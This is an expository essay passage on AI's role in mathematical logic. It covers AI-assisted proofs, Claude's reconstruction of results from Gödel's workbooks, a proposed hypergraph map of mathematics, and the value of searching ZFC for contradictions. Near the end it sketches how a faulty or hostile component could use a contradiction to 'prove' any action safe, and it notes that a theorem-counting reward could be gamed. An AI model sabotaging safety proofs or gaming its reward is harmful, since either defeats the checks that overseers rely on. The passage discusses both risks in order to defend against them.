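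AI systems have begun to contribute to this field. *Lévy-Montague reflection is $\Pi^1_1$-conservative over $\mathsf{WKL}_0$* (2026) shows that adding a reflection principle to WKL₀, a theory weaker than ACA₀, yields no new $\Pi^1_1$ theorems. Its author says the main obstacle was that the result looked too good to be true. Claude Fable 5 proposed the most important construction and noticed one consequence by itself, but the author had to write the proof of the main technical lemma because the model could not handle the details alone.

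*Approximate Counting and the Provability of Combinatorial Principles* (2026) studies what weak theories can prove, and one of its main proofs still relies on a lemma that GPT 5.6 devised. AI also helps with routine work. Logicians keep a database of which principles imply which, called the Reverse Mathematics Zoo. For *The weakness of typicality* (2026), Claude Opus 5 converted this database to a different way of comparing principles.

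### Which questions to give up on

A system could save a great deal of computing if it knew which statements its axioms neither prove nor refute. But if ZFC is consistent, no program recognises exactly the statements independent of it. If one did, we could run it on any sentence A while searching for proofs of A and of ¬A. One of the three would eventually succeed, so we could always find out whether ZFC proves A, which no program can do for every A.

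Particular statements can still be proved independent. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026), which describes plans to check such proofs by computer, explains one approach to the continuum hypothesis. If ZFC proved the hypothesis, adding the hypothesis's negation to ZFC would produce a contradiction. A version of forcing turns any such contradiction into a contradiction in ZFC itself. So if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove the hypothesis. The assumption of consistency is unavoidable, because any theory that leaves a statement unproved is consistent, and ZFC cannot prove its own consistency.

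A related kind of result shows that one theory is consistent if and only if another is. *Order-preserving maps of the Turing degrees* (2026) proves this for ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal and a theory about degrees of uncomputability that has only a weak form of the axiom of choice. The author sketched the strategy, and ChatGPT helped fill in the proofs.

Giving up on a problem without an independence proof may be a mistake. In the 1970s Judith Roitman asked whether, if one infinite size is ℵ₁, a second must be ℵ₁ too. The first is the smallest number of functions on the whole numbers needed for every such function to be eventually below one of them. The second is the smallest size of an infinite family of infinite sets of whole numbers in which any two sets share only finitely many members and to which no further set can be added without breaking this rule.

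Set theorists expected forcing to produce a universe where the answer is no. Saharon Shelah had suggested a method, but nobody knew how to carry out a single step of it. In *$\mathfrak{d}=\omega_1$ implies $\mathfrak{a}=\omega_1$*, Pelayo-Gómez (2026) instead proved in ZFC, with AI help, that the answer is yes. The obvious way to build the required family deals with every infinite set of whole numbers separately, which can take more than ℵ₁ stages. Pelayo-Gómez uses the functions to sort the sets into classes and deals with a whole class at each stage, so ℵ₁ stages are enough. The paper also shows that the step Shelah needed is impossible in any universe where the continuum hypothesis holds.

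A system could also try to predict which questions it will eventually answer. Logical induction gives a theoretical account of such predictions, but even rough ones could be useful. OpenAI's model failed on most of the open problems it tried, so knowing in advance which ones to skip would have saved most of the effort. However, the system would still have to try some problems it expects to fail on, because otherwise it would never find out when it was too pessimistic.

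### Gödel's workbooks

AI has also helped to recover an old independence proof. In the early 1940s Gödel filled 16 workbooks with 1,009 pages on logic and mathematics, much of it in an obsolete German shorthand. The Finnish logician Jan von Plato, who says he is one of only six people who can read the shorthand, has led a project on the workbooks since 2017. The mathematical work went at about a page a week. In September 2026 he gave Claude his transcriptions, six of his books on Gödel and other literature. elDiarioAR's *La IA revela los descubrimientos ocultos en los cuadernos* reports that within a couple of days he had a 650-page account of the workbooks, which he then had to check page by page.

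Claude identified 663 theorems for which Gödel had a proof, a sketch of a proof or an idea for one. UA.News' *AI helped uncover hundreds of unknown theorems in Gödel’s notes* reports that when researchers checked them in Coq, about 400 were correct as stated, about 200 needed clearer wording or extra assumptions, and about 50 were false. Gödel himself had marked some of the false ones "falsch", according to UA.News' *AI has deciphered 1,000 pages of mathematician Kurt Gödel's notes*. Von Plato says the workbooks anticipate dozens of results from the 1970s and 1980s and contain 14 topics that nobody has developed since.

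One of Claude's first tasks concerned the axiom of choice. Gödel had shown in the 1930s that the other axioms of set theory do not refute it, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that they do not prove it either. In 1966 Gödel said that he had proved the second result in the 1940s but could not reconstruct the proof from his notes. Claude reconstructed it, and the reconstruction passed Coq's checks. Von Plato thinks Gödel had made a mistake in a definition that he had written down correctly two years earlier.

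Joel David Hamkins, who had not seen the reconstruction, said it would be outstanding if confirmed, but that historians still had to determine how much of it was Gödel's and how much was the AI's. Coq can't determine this because it checks only whether a proof is valid. Some of the material in Gödel's papers was already known about. ITEM (2023), a research institute in Paris, announced a seminar at which von Plato would discuss a book-length summary of Gödel's results from 1940 to 1942, most of them new.

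### A map of mathematics

Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, propose using AI to explore mathematics as a whole, much as a space probe explores a planet. They picture everything a formal system proves as a *hypergraph*, a network whose links can join more than two points. Each point is a provable statement, and each link is a use of a rule of inference, connecting its premises to its conclusion. Human mathematics is a tiny part of this network, and they call that part a ribbon.

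Almost everything else in the network is worthless. If we join 10 theorems in pairs with "and", then keep joining the results the same way, we get about 100 statements after one round, 10,000 after two and 10³² after five. All are true and none is interesting. Barkeshli and colleagues ask whether some mathematical property distinguishes the ribbon from the rest, so that an AI could find it without being told what people care about.

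One suggested property of a theorem is its *efficiency*, the total length of the statements in its simplest proof divided by the length of the theorem itself. A 100-symbol theorem whose simplest proof has a million symbols has an efficiency of 10,000, and citing it saves repeating a long argument.

Efficiency can give absurd results when measured over the whole network. The short self-referential sentence whose proofs in PA all have more than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is far more "efficient" than anything in a textbook. Barkeshli and colleagues offer efficiency only as one candidate measure, and they note that a program can calculate it for a finite part of the network but not for the whole.

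They also suggest looking for hubs, which many other results depend on, and for bottlenecks that connect different fields. Their most developed idea is that human mathematics is unusually *compressible*, because definitions and lemmas build on one another. If each lemma in a chain of about 345 uses the previous one twice, writing out the last proof in full would take about 10¹⁰⁴ copies of the first. The longest proof in Lean's library Mathlib does grow from about 600 lines to a length of about 10¹⁰⁴ when expanded into basic terms. A companion paper, *Compression is all you need* (2026), compares a mathematical model of this process with data from Mathlib.

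By contrast, a statement that some long, arbitrary formula has no satisfying assignment may have no proof much shorter than an exhaustive check. Barkeshli and colleagues expect even AI systems a billion times faster than people to need compressible proofs, since they couldn't write out 10¹⁰⁰ steps either.

The explorers they have in mind would repeat four steps:

1. Choose a problem or make a conjecture.
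2. Try to solve it within a time limit.
3. Learn from the attempt, and turn patterns that keep recurring into definitions.
4. Decide which results to keep.

Nobody knows how to reward such a system for doing interesting mathematics. If it earned a reward for every new theorem, it could collect rewards forever by joining old theorems with "and". One alternative is to reward it for improving at a broad task, such as solving randomly chosen equations in whole numbers. It would then value new concepts for helping it improve.

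Barkeshli and colleagues list ten criteria for autonomous discovery. For instance, a system should propose its own theorems and definitions, pick out a few as discoveries, give reasons for its choice, and keep building on old discoveries to make new ones. In April 2026 they saw no generally accepted case of an AI making a discovery by itself, except in narrowly defined searches. One test they propose is solving many famous problems, which AI has since done, but people chose those problems.

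They call the study of the network *computational metamathematics*. It could begin with existing libraries of formal proofs. AI systems could then explore just beyond known mathematics, keep the part that resembles it, and repeat. A first look at one library suggests this will be difficult. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 308,129 definitions, theorems and other items with 8.4 million links between them. It found that how central an item is in the network reflects its role in the Lean language, not its mathematical importance.

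An AI's map might also differ from ours. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that language models produced their own proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The models were more likely to depart from the human proofs where the proofs were complex, and changing the instructions did not remove their distinctive style. But these models had learned from human mathematics, so the experiment does not show how much the work of a system that learned alone would differ from ours.

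Barkeshli and colleagues accept that the network may have no notable structure, and that human mathematics may not stand out within it. Mathematics would then be more like art or engineering, and an AI would have to understand people and the physical world to know which theorems matter to us.

### How little mathematics science needs

Most of these discoveries might make no practical difference. In *Why a Little Bit Goes a Long Way* (1992), Solomon Feferman argued that science needs only weak axioms. He had designed a system called W, after Hermann Weyl, who rebuilt much of the theory of real numbers from modest assumptions in 1918. Feferman and Gerhard Jäger proved that every arithmetical theorem of W is also a theorem of PA. Feferman's working hypothesis was that W is enough for all, or almost all, of the mathematics that scientists use, including that of quantum theory.

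This is possible because applied mathematics rarely needs a theorem in its most general form. Textbooks usually assume that every non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Scientists approximate a quantity step by step, so it is usually enough to know that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit. If Feferman is right, engineers don't need large cardinals or an answer to the continuum hypothesis.

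Pure mathematicians need a larger universe of sets, and *A Foundation for the Core Mathematician* proposes one containing any set of real numbers that might conceivably arise in their work. The construction starts with the real numbers, adds sets in stages, and stops at the first stage that adds no new sets of real numbers.

Feferman's case is strong for physics but weaker for computing. The graph minor theorem, whose proof needs much more than PA, implies that a fast test exists for any property of networks that survives deleting parts and merging connected points. Being drawable on paper without crossing lines is one such property. Even when a weaker system can prove a result, stronger axioms may give a proof short enough to find. And an agent that relies on proofs to approve its successors has a practical reason to care whether its proof system is consistent, even if its other tasks need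 only weak mathematics.

### How much computing to spend on checking ZFC

Suppose a system has a million processors, and let V be the value of everything it can do with them in a year. It is considering a year-long search for a contradiction in ZFC. The following numbers are invented, but they show what the decision depends on:

- The probability that ZFC is inconsistent is 1 in 1,000.
- If there is a contradiction, the search has a 1% chance of finding it.
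- 1% of V depends on results that need ZFC. The rest depends on results that also have proofs in PA or another weak system.
- Nine-tenths of the results that need ZFC would survive once someone repaired the axioms, much as mathematicians did after the paradoxes around 1900.

A contradiction would therefore affect 0.1% of V. Even if finding it saved all of that, the search would be worth only 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.001 × V on average, or a hundred-millionth of V. That would justify running one processor for about 15 minutes a day. If everything depended on ZFC and no repair were possible, the search would be worth a thousand times as much, enough to justify running ten processors all year.

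An unsuccessful search would be little reassurance, since it would only lower the probability of a contradiction from 0.1% to 0.099%. A system that wanted to know the answer for its own sake might put far more resources into the search, but it would still have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a contradiction.

The practical stakes are higher if the system takes irreversible actions whenever ZFC proves them safe. A faulty or hostile component that found a contradiction could then derive a proof that any action is safe, putting all of V at risk. If the component had a 1% chance of finding an existing contradiction, the expected loss would be 0.001 × 0.01 × V, or a hundred-thousandth of V. A search with an independent 1% chance of finding it first would prevent only a hundredth of this loss. In reality the search would do somewhat better, because a contradiction that is easy for one program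 to find is also easier for another.

Redoing the safety proofs in PA, where possible, would prevent almost all of the loss without anyone having to find the contradiction. On these numbers, it would justify using up to ten processors, while the search would justify only a tenth of one. Reverse mathematics is therefore a better use of processors here than searching for contradictions. Checking the proof checker may be better still, since researchers found several bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026 alone, while nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC in about a century.
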